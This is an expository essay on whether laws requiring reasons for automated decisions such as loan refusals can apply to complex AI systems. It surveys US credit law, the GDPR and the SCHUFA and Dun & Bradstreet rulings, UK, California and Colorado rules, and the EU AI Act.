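# Legal duties to explain automated decisions, and whether they can hold for complex AI systems

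## Why the law asks for reasons, and what makes a system hard to explain

An automated decision is one that a computer system makes or materially shapes about a person, such as whether she gets a loan, a job interview or a housing benefit. Several bodies of law require the organisation responsible to tell the person why the decision went against her. Lenders in the United States have had to give applicants the reasons for a refusal since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and lawyers have long argued over how far it also gives them a right to an explanation. Courts also require public agencies to give reasons.

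The oldest of these duties developed when lenders scored applicants with simple tables. Some organisations now let large language models make decisions about people. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, are large language models. Often one company, the developer, builds the system, and another, the deployer, uses it to make decisions about people and has to account for the result.

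### One refused loan, three systems

Suppose a bank uses a points table to decide who gets a loan. Each fact on the application form earns a fixed number of points, and the bank refuses anyone whose total falls below a cut-off. If it refuses a woman a four-year loan, it can easily and truthfully tell her why: she lost most of her points on the length of the loan and her short credit history. Anyone with the table and her form can redo the sum.

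In the second version, the bank uses an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the form that ends in a small number, and the program adds up the numbers from hundreds of trees to estimate the risk that she will default. According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), such ensembles dominate credit benchmarks, and lenders are unwilling to give up this advantage over simpler models. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) trained an ordinary ensemble of 300 trees, each with up to six questions, on mortgage records. A complete and accurate account of one decision by that model would list up to 1,800 answers, and the applicant would learn almost nothing from it.

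Lenders therefore summarise their reasons. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a sample refusal letter for an applicant in a German credit dataset. The letter puts the applicant's risk at 70% against a limit of 25%, names the length of the loan as the strongest factor, says that the credit history counted in the applicant's favour, and suggests a loan of about 18 months. A language model wrote it from figures that a separate method had computed about the scoring model. The study rates the letter as fully faithful because it reports the size, direction and order of those figures correctly. The letter could still be wrong about the decision, because this rating does not test whether the figures describe the scoring model correctly.

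In the third version, the bank gives a language model the whole file, including bank statements and the employer's letter, and asks for a decision with reasons. The model gives fluent reasons. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden in the Reasons* that such reasons may reveal little about what drove the decision. They built 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications, and the two versions in each pair differed only in the neighbourhood's relative income and share of minority residents. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 54.7% of the New York applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods. It refused 34.0% of the same applications when they carried the data of a matched White neighbourhood.

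The models had to choose their reasons from nine standard codes, such as debt-to-income ratio or credit history, and none of the codes named the neighbourhood. When an applicant was refused because of the neighbourhood, every code except the catch-all "other" was at best incomplete. The models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the size of the gap may be different in frontier models. But the experiment shows that a sensible-looking list of reasons can omit the decisive input, and an applicant who saw only her own letter could not have noticed the omission.

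### Kinds of explanation

A bank can explain how its system works in general or why it made one decision. If the system is a points table, the general explanation also covers the single decision, because a rejected applicant can work out her own score from the table. A general explanation of an ensemble of models doesn't do this, because a list of the factors that matter most across all applicants may leave out the one that led to her rejection.

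Stating the cause of a decision also differs from justifying it. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) describes an explanation as picking out the main factors that led to a decision, while a justification adds why the decision is right and just. A decision made by machine learning can be explained but not justified when it rests on a statistical pattern that no one can make sense of. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) calls such patterns nonintuitive and borrows the example of a marketer who chooses which shoe advertisements to show people based on the fruit they eat at breakfast. A bank that relied on a pattern like that could accurately state the cause of a refusal but not justify it.

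The summary letter in the second version of the story is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a method separate from the scoring model produced it after the decision. An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the decision, rather than something that merely sounds plausible. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that this definition leaves open what an explanation claims. Suppose that a long loan and a short credit history were each enough for the application to be refused. The refusal did not depend on the loan's length, because a shorter loan would still have been refused. But the length was sufficient, because the application would have been refused even if everything else had been favourable. "Because of the length of the loan" is therefore false if it means that the refusal depended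 on the length, but true if it means that the length was sufficient.

Two forms of explanation recur in this field. An attribution is a number that measures how much each input contributed to an output. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the second form into the legal debate. It gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. The paper's definition holds all other variables constant and prefers the smallest change that alters the result. A counterfactual explanation describes how the output depends on the inputs, so a lender can produce one without examining the model's internals.

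Recourse is narrower than a counterfactual because it covers only changes that the person could make to reverse the decision. "If you were three years younger" may be a true counterfactual, but nobody can act on it. An actionable counterfactual can also mislead. For example, it may assume that a person's savings stay fixed when her income rises, though she will probably change her savings as well.

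### What a duty to explain is for

The simplest purpose of an explanation is to let people correct errors, and it requires the least from the model. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual about that ratio would reveal the mistake, but many other counterfactuals are also true, and the bank may well send her one of those instead. The bank would do better to show her the data on file and ask whether it is right, which would work equally well for a points table and a language model.

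Contesting a decision takes more than knowing the reasons for it. Huang and Grote define contestability as information a person can use to support a demand that the decision-maker revoke a decision, and they require evidence strong enough to trigger a review. In one of their examples, a health model rates a vegan man at high risk of chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to be low in iron. He has thalassemia, a blood disorder that leaves him with too much iron. To object, he has to learn that his diet drove the prediction and know some medicine. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) illustrates the general point with a borrower who is refused a loan and told that her credit history is too short and her debts too high. She knows why the lender refused her but has no way to show that the refusal was wrong.

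A person seeking recourse wants a different outcome next time and takes for granted that the decision was sound. A person looking for unlawful grounds suspects that it was not, and wants to know whether the answer would have changed had she been of another race or sex, which are facts that recourse must leave out. Huang and Grote conclude that no single counterfactual can serve both people. They add that a refusal gives grounds for complaint if a different race, with all else equal, would have changed the answer, even if race was not the main reason.

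Testing for this takes more work as the number of characteristics grows. A model might treat white applicants and male applicants like everyone else and still favour white men, so a full check has to cover combinations of characteristics. Three characteristics have seven combinations, and ten have about a thousand. A lender free to choose which counterfactuals to disclose can also choose harmless ones. Huang and Grote would therefore let people put their own queries to the model, with a case worker to help. They would limit the number of queries because enough answers could allow someone to reconstruct the model or infer private data. One person's result is also weak evidence about a whole group, for which an investigator needs many comparisons of the kind that Agarwal and colleagues made. They found that one model with almost no gap in refusals still attached more reasons to the refusals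 from minority neighbourhoods.

The last purpose, disciplining the decision-maker, takes effect before anyone reads an explanation. Shanklin and colleagues quote the reasoning behind the 1976 credit amendments: "Only if creditors know they must explain their decisions" will they be deterred from discriminating. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues object that giving reasons improves decisions by making a person slow down and take care, and that it has no such effect on a prediction program. In their view, machine-made explanations are good at lending authority to a decision, which is dangerous when the explanation is wrong.

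This seems right about the moment of decision but less convincing about the lender as a whole. People choose the model, its inputs and its cut-off, and they can do so knowing they will have to give honest reasons later. That pressure disappears if a lender can get away with an innocuous reason, so this purpose calls for explanations that an outsider can check against the system, and a record of how and why people built it as they did.

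### Where the difficulty comes from

Some obstacles to explanation are unrelated to complexity. Selbst and Barocas set aside two that are older than machine learning: secrecy, where a company withholds how its system works, and lack of expertise, where the code is open but the reader cannot follow it. They use "inscrutable" only for rules so numerous and entangled that nobody can work through them, even with full access.

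Selbst and Barocas point to how a system's inputs relate to its output: whether the output moves steadily as an input rises, whether it ever reverses direction or jumps, and how many variables a person must keep in mind at once. The number of parameters is the most visible cause of difficulty, but size alone does not make a system inscrutable. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts the leading models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters. A points table with ten thousand rows would still be a sum, and a reader could take each row by itself.

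Interactions between inputs make a system especially hard to explain. For example, a long loan and a recent change of job might each add nothing to the estimated risk alone, but add ten percentage points together. An attribution method that reports five points for each has divided the ten by a rule of its own, because nothing in the model determines how to split them.

Unstructured input lacks the named features that the older debate took for granted. Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018 that credit models mostly used features which experts had made by hand, such as length of employment, so each input already had a name that an applicant would recognise. When a language model works from a file of letters and statements, someone has to decide what counts as a factor before anyone can say which factor mattered. A factor could be a word, a sentence, or a fact that three documents jointly imply.

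A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same file can produce an approval on one run and a refusal on the next. Deployers can turn off this random selection, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The model's arithmetic remains a smaller source of randomness, because its results vary with the chip and with how many requests the chip processes together. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found this variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8, the range where undecided cases fall.

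Zhang and Chu ran a model with four billion parameters on 204,204 records and counted the people whose results changed. A common setting that rounds numbers more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one chip and 39 on another. Of all the people whose result changed on either chip, only 38% saw it change on both. A stricter setting changed no decisions, so a deployer can control this source of variation. Running a larger model in a compressed format had a much bigger effect. In a task that classified people by employment status, the compressed model selected 54% of them instead of 45%.

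AI models are updated often, so the one that made a decision may no longer exist when someone asks about the decision. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested four commercial language models as venture investors in September 2025 and went back a year later. Providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used. The fourth still ran under its old name and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its earlier size. In a credit experiment in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), a routine model refresh moved an applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor with only the new model could not reproduce the old refusal, and the new model's explanation did not account for it.

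A bank can archive a model that it runs itself, but if it rents one over the internet, it can send inputs without being able to inspect the computations or keep a version from being withdrawn. It may not learn when the model changes. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model in service may not be the one described in the compliance documents. The bank then owes an explanation, but the developer holds much of the evidence. This problem is more contractual than mathematical, and a bank can avoid it by using an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that anyone with enough computing power can run a fixed version of such a model and study its workings. Even without access to a model's internals, a bank can still test counterfactuals, as long as the model that made the decision also answers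 the new query.

### How a duty could depend on complexity

A duty to explain could grow with a system's complexity. An applicant can work out a good deal about a points table but almost nothing about a language model, so she needs more help to understand the language model equally well. Selbst and Barocas's remedy for nonintuitive patterns is to document how a model was developed and what its builders considered and rejected, which would mostly burden complex systems. A heavier duty could deter lenders from using more accurate models, and more documentation would not necessarily help applicants.

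The duty to explain could instead shrink, so that deployers owe only the explanations their system allows. They would not have to do the impossible or give up a better model. But this would also reward them for choosing an opaque model, since a lender that replaced its points table with a language model would owe its customers less explanation. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people exaggerate how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure, because a deployer can still reveal a system's objectives and training data. It also argues that opacity may help decision-makers avoid accountability.

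The explanation required could instead depend on something other than the system's complexity. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) proposes that, for now, AI systems be held to the same standard as humans in the same position. The standard could also depend on the stakes. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) observes that source code often adds little to an explanation, but that authorities investigating an accident will demand it. Han considers how much authority the system has, so that a model that summarises a loan file for a human officer creates a lighter burden of proof than the same model with power to refuse the loan. Under any of these approaches, the bank owes the woman the same explanation whether it used the table, the trees or the language model, provided the system had the same authority over the decision. If the bank cannot get that explanation from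 the language model, it has failed to meet the duty.

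## Whether a duty to explain applies

Whether the bank owes the woman an explanation depends on what kind of decision it made, how much the system contributed, which organisation used the system, and when the decision was made. The kind of decision comes first because it alone sometimes settles the question.

### The kind of decision

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to send a notice when it refuses credit, whether a person, a points table or a language model made the decision. The lender must normally do this within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it offers a smaller loan or a higher rate instead and the applicant accepts, the Act does not count that as an adverse action requiring notice. Public authorities' duty to give reasons also generally depends on the type of decision, not the tool used to make it.

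Legislators wrote the other regimes specifically for automated decisions, and each applies only to decisions that meet some test of seriousness. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) summarises Article 22(1) of the GDPR as concerning decisions with legal effects or "similarly significant impacts". The United Kingdom kept that test when it replaced its own version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. California's rules on automated decision-making, which the state's privacy agency completed in 2025, instead list the fields they cover: lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment and health care.

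Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* has a similar list and adds insurance, essential government services and public benefits. A Colorado deployer owes an explanation only after an adverse outcome, such as a refusal. A worse price or worse terms count only if they are reasonably likely to materially limit the person's access, so a slightly higher interest rate probably would not count.

Exemptions narrow these lists considerably. Colorado's statute excludes fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, so a bank that freezes an account because a model flagged possible laundering does not have to give notice under it. The statute also exempts most decisions by health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law, and treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules. California's privacy statute does not cover personal information already governed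 by federal financial privacy law. This excludes most consumer loans from banks, even though lending is on the state's list, so the statute is more likely to apply to employers and landlords.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III to make a decision about them. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that the annex includes systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness but not those for detecting financial fraud. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. According to the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 86*, the person must also "consider" that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That wording gives some weight to the person's own view, unlike Colorado's definition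 of an adverse outcome.

### How much the system contributed

The GDPR has the narrowest wording. Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so on a strict reading a lender could avoid it by having an employee click to approve each decision.

The EU's Court of Justice made the duty to explain harder to avoid in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA disclosed only its general method and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have been left without an explanation, since the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not have made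 a decision it had to explain.

The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score is therefore in much the same position as the one in *SCHUFA*. It is much less clear whether a duty to explain applies when officers weigh the score alongside other factors and often depart from it.

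British law now treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and whoever applies the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. California's rules are more specific. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and a human counts as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

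Colorado's duty to explain applies even when the system contributes far less to the decision than the GDPR requires. A system "materially influences" a decision if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The Colorado General Assembly listed scoring, ranking, recommending and classifying among the ways an output can do this, and excluded incidental or clerical uses. Suppose a bank officer interviews each applicant, checks references and then looks at a score, which tips one borderline decision towards refusal. The bank owes that applicant an explanation in Colorado, but probably not under the GDPR.

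The AI Act's threshold is roughly similar to Colorado's. Article 86 covers a decision that the deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, so it can apply even when a human considers the output before deciding. *EU AI Act Decoded*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output, but the article does not contain that word. If courts interpret the article as if it did, a deployer could avoid the duty by showing that other evidence carried more weight. Otherwise, an output that played a real but secondary part may be enough to trigger the duty.

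### Which organisation owes the explanation

In most regimes the deployer must explain the decision, but after *SCHUFA* the GDPR can put that duty on the company that produced the score. In the later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a mobile phone operator turned a customer away because of an automated credit assessment. According to Arthur Cox, the customer sought the explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment. In Colorado, the phone company itself would owe the notice if the refusal fell within one of the listed fields. Under the GDPR, a lender that rejects every application below a cut-off without human involvement can also owe an explanation for its own refusal.

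A bank's position is more difficult when it builds its own tool on another company's frontier model. Colorado requires developers to give deployers the information they need for their notices, but only if the developer marketed, configured, licensed or otherwise supplied the system for consequential decisions. The developer of a general-purpose model may not have done any of these. In that case, the bank still owes the applicant a notice but cannot use the statute to make the developer help.

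The amended AI Act has a comparable gap. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) releases a system's original developer from the duty to assist anyone who turns it into a high-risk system, if the developer clearly specified that nobody should do so. A bank that buys a model as a component has more protection, because the company building the high-risk system must have a written agreement with the model's supplier on information and technical access. The EU has postponed both provisions.

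### Which date applies

Colorado's statute covers decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, regardless of when the person applied. A bank that rejects an applicant on 6 January 2027 must therefore give notice under the statute, even if the person applied in 2026. The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. California's requirements take effect the same day for businesses already using such technology. The British provisions have applied since February 2026.

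On the wording alone, the AI Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, has applied since 2 August 2026. Most summaries of the 2026 amendment report that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, moved from that date to 2 December 2027. But of those rules, the European Parliament and Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the main duties of developers and deployers. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments go from Article 77 to Article 95 without changing it, so it kept the Act's general starting date.

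A bank could still argue that nobody can use the right yet. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in Chapter III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the classification rules start only in December 2027. On this argument, no credit-scoring system is high-risk in law until then. An applicant could reply that Annex III already lists the systems and that the legislature delayed only three sections. The recital on the delay also attributes it to missing technical standards and late national authorities, and a bank needs neither to tell an applicant why it rejected her. The applicant's reading seems better, though a court could accept either.

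Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle for her. As amended, it applies "this Regulation" to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the Chapter III date only if the design of those systems later changes significantly. Operators, as the Act defines them, include deployers. The clause makes an exception for the Act's banned practices but not for Article 86. Read literally, it exempts a private bank from Article 86 for any scoring system that went into service before December 2027, which currently means all of them. The recital explaining the clause is about selling and certifying systems, so a court might limit the exemption to those matters. Until one does, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

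If the literal reading is right, a lender could use an old points table for decades without having to explain its decisions under Article 86. A lender using a frontier model would probably lose the exemption much sooner, because developers often replace these models and a new model may well count as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

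Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the article matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR. It would therefore be used mainly for decisions in which a human took a real part.

The GDPR's own threshold may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that a company could treat a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make such decisions easier to justify, but it would not much change which decisions count as automated, because the proposal keeps the word "solely". The proposal is part of a wider package than the AI amendment, and Parliament was still working on it in June 2026, according to Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement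 to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations*. The AI amendment adopted in July did not change Article 22.

| Regime | Trigger | Who owes the explanation | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusal of credit, by any method | Lender | Usually 30 days from a complete application | In force |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similar effects, including a score on which others draw strongly | Whoever made the decision or the score | One month from a request, extendable | May 2018 |
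| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Organisation that decides | One month from an access request, extendable | February 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, with significant effects | Deployer | None fixed | 2 August 2026 on its wording, but existing systems may be exempt |
| California rules | Significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces a human | Business using the technology | 45 days from a request, extendable | 1 January 2027 |
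| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse outcome that a system materially influenced | Deployer | 30 days after the decision, without a request | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

### When a model summarises and a person decides

Suppose the bank gives its loan officers a language model that reads each applicant's bank statements and letters and writes a one-page summary, without a score. An officer reads the summary and approves or refuses the loan. Many organisations would call this a human decision with some clerical help, and for some applicants they would be right.

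In the United States the bank must give the federal credit notice either way. Colorado's statute has two exclusions that seem to fit this tool, and the bank would rely on both. One covers a tool that an individual uses "solely" to summarise, organise or present information for human review. The other covers summaries for human review as long as the system produces no "score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference" that materially influences the decision.

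Much then depends on how the model phrases its summaries. "Overdrawn on eleven days in March" reports what is in the file, but "Struggles to manage her money" classifies the applicant. If that classification affects the outcome, the exclusion no longer applies. A language model can shift from reporting to classifying without anyone having configured it to do so. The statute could therefore cover the tool for one applicant but not the next, and the bank would have to read the summaries to know which notices it owes.

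A summary can also decide a case by what it omits. If the model leaves out a letter confirming a pay rise, the officer may refuse an applicant she would have approved after reading the full file, even though the summary contains no score or recommendation. The applicant could argue that choosing which facts matter is itself an inference about her, and an omission that changes the result seems to deserve at least as much weight as an adjective. But this argument stretches the text, and the bank could answer that every summary leaves things out. The Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general power to clarify "materially influence" with presumptions and examples, which could settle the point.

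Under the GDPR, the answer depends on the officer's role. The decision is not solely automated if she opens the file when something looks odd and sometimes disagrees with the summary. If she reads only the summary and refuses almost everyone whose summary sounds negative, the applicant can invoke *SCHUFA*. But that case concerned a numerical probability from an outside agency, and extending it to a written summary from the bank's own software would be a new step. The applicant might do better to argue that the officer's part was a formality. European data protection authorities have long held that human involvement must be more than token and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

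The British test gives roughly the same result. In California, the more realistic example is an employer screening job applicants. An officer who reads only the summary probably fails the requirement to analyse other relevant information, in which case the employer would owe an explanation even though a person made every decision.

The AI Act raises a different difficulty, because the summariser may not be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. Sidley notes that a developer relying on this exemption must still register the system. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people by processing personal data to evaluate matters such as their economic situation or reliability. Summarising one applicant's income, debts and missed payments comes close to profiling. The Commission had published only draft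 guidelines on classification by the summer of 2026, and the Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2027 as the deadline for the final version.

Human sign-off can therefore remove the duty under the GDPR, British law and California's rules, but only if the person signing actually makes the decision. The duty remains despite sign-off under United States credit law, under Colorado's statute if the system materially influenced the result, and under Article 86 of the EU AI Act if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output.

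A low rate of disagreement with the model raises the suspicion that a bank's officers aren't really making the decisions, but it proves little, because an officer who studied every file might still agree with a good summary 95 times out of 100. The bank could learn more by adding a few summaries with known errors to the queue and counting how many its officers catch, or by logging how often they open the underlying documents.

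An officer's involvement also counts only if she understands the system to some degree. California requires her to know how to interpret its output. In Colorado, a person who gets an adverse outcome can ask for "meaningful human review", and the reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output. A bank that cannot explain its language model to an applicant may therefore be unable to give her a proper review either. But the statute requires the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and such a bank would probably rely on that qualification.

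## What European Union law requires an explanation to contain

The GDPR requires organisations to give a person "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and to explain what the processing means for that person and what consequences they envisage. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this information when they obtain the person's data, whether from that person or from someone else. Article 15 requires them to provide it when the person asks.

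None of these articles mentions an explanation. Neither does Article 22(3), which gives people the right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation's articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

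### The dispute over a right to explanation

In a 2017 article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi concluded from this wording that the GDPR contained no right to explanation. They distinguished information about how a system works in general from the reasons for a particular decision. Organisations must give the information required by Articles 13 and 14 before any decision is made, so it can only be general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they read it the same way. On their reading, a bank could describe its scoring method without explaining why it had refused a particular applicant.

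Selbst and Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*. They argued that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must at least help her use her rights. These include the right to contest the decision, which she can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it. A right to explanation would then follow from the articles themselves, whatever the status of the recital.

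The two readings lead to nearly the same result for a points table, but they diverge sharply for a language model.

### A ten-euro phone contract

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the question in the case of an Austrian customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had used an automated assessment to rate her credit standing as too low. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain. D&B went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

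In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that D&B had broken Article 15. The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that D&B had already provided enough information, although the company had added nothing since the ruling. CK then sued the city in Vienna's Administrative Court.

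That court noticed that what D&B had told CK seemed to be false. The information showed her with very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what D&B would have to disclose. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the expert's minimum was:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
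- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that D&B gave CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earn the same value, as when everyone in one age band gets the same number

So that CK could check the answer, the expert also asked for a list of scores that D&B had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's adviser in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, instead describes this item as full details of at least 25 comparable people. Either version would help CK do this, because D&B would find it much harder to invent a formula that fitted her score and those of 25 other people than one that fitted hers alone.

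### What the Court decided

The Vienna court asked whether Article 15 required all this. The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", which different language versions of the GDPR render as "useful", "relevant" or "important", and held that a good explanation must be all three. It then reasoned that the information is meant to help people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Citing recital 71 in support, the Court concluded that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

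This largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the recital is not binding by itself, but the Court used it to interpret a binding article.

D&B must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data to obtain her particular result (paragraph 58). The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. The Court applied this requirement to the contradiction in CK's case. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the result D&B had reported to her, D&B must explain the difference and how it obtained the real profile.

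The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement (paragraph 59), so the Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, and the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing, must still provide an explanation when the operations are complex (paragraph 61). The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the system used that data.

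As an example, the Court said in paragraph 62 that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. But transparency and intelligibility concern the form of an explanation, and a court could still ask whether a list of counterfactuals describes the procedure and principles.

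Richard de la Tour had proposed that the information let the person confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result, but the Court did not repeat this. It said only that a person can check the accuracy of her own data under a different part of Article 15. CK is therefore entitled to a true explanation, but it is doubtful that she is entitled to the information she would need to verify it.

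### Trade secrets

An Austrian statute had supported D&B's claim to secrecy by generally denying people access to their data where access would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out a general exclusion of this kind. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see, but the person should still receive some information.

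Richard de la Tour expected such conflicts to be rare, since a person who has no right to the algorithm will seldom need to see anything secret. The blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) is more critical, because consumers still cannot obtain the weight of each factor directly from an agency that claims secrecy. The Vienna court had also worried that a person who never sees the details may be unable to challenge them.

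The procedure could partly solve the problem of verification. A regulator with the formula and other people's scores could run the check the expert wanted for CK without showing her the formula or the scores. But the Court did not require regulators to do this, and they would need staff who understand the model.

Companies also lose the protection if they do not use the procedure. In May 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against another credit agency that had claimed trade secrecy. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the agency had neither identified what was secret nor submitted it, although the court had asked repeatedly.

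### How national courts and regulators have applied the ruling

A regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth, has given the most precise instructions so far. A woman had applied to several banks for loans of about 3,000 euros, and all had refused her. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the court ordered the credit agency to list the data behind each score it had sent out and to state, for every item, what the score would have been without it. If removing similar items one at a time makes no difference, the agency must remove them together and report the result. For example, two unpaid bills might each be enough to lower a score, so deleting only one would change nothing.

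The court derived this method from paragraph 62. It reasoned that a formula would be useless to the woman but valuable to competitors, while knowing the effect of each item would help her avoid whatever harmed her score without letting anyone rebuild the system. It also awarded her 3,000 euros for the feeling of powerlessness. The court did not discuss one limit of the method. Deleting an income from a file is different from raising it, so the answers may not tell her what would happen if she earned more.

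In November 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided the dispute that had led to the *SCHUFA* ruling. SCHUFA had given an applicant with no negative entries a score of 85.96% and classed her as a "significantly increased to high risk". According to IHK Saarland's *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), the court held that abstract or general information is not enough and that SCHUFA must give an individual account of how it produced the score. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the company may keep its formula secret but must rank the factors by influence, describe how changes in them would alter the score, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk.

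The Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) reached a similar result in a case about an electricity and gas supplier. The supplier welcomed a man as a new customer, then cancelled the contract within a minute because of a score from the agency KSV1870. When he asked for an explanation, the agency listed its variables and told him that each could have a positive, negative or neutral effect. The authority found that this explained nothing, because any effect must be one of those three. It ordered the agency to disclose the specific data it had used, the mathematical and statistical principles of the calculation and the importance of each input, in terms that an average person can understand.

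The authority gave the energy supplier the same order. The supplier had refused him automatically based on the agency's score, apparently because it turned away everyone with a score of 400 or higher. The automatic refusal was lawful because the supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month and could not realistically check each by hand. But it still had to explain the refusal, including how the agency had calculated the score. The authority's decision was open to appeal.

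Not all courts have gone in this direction. In April 2025, a regional court in Munich dismissed a claim over a credit score (LG München II, 2025). It found no automated decision under Article 22, and held that the controller could in any case keep its algorithm secret. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), also confined the right to decisions that were actually made. It overturned a ruling in favour of a man whose credit score a mail-order company had looked up, because the lower court had not established what the company then decided, and a merely possible effect is not enough. LG Bayreuth was more generous to the claimant. Once she had shown that a bank refused her, the court presumed that the bank had relied on the score it paid for.

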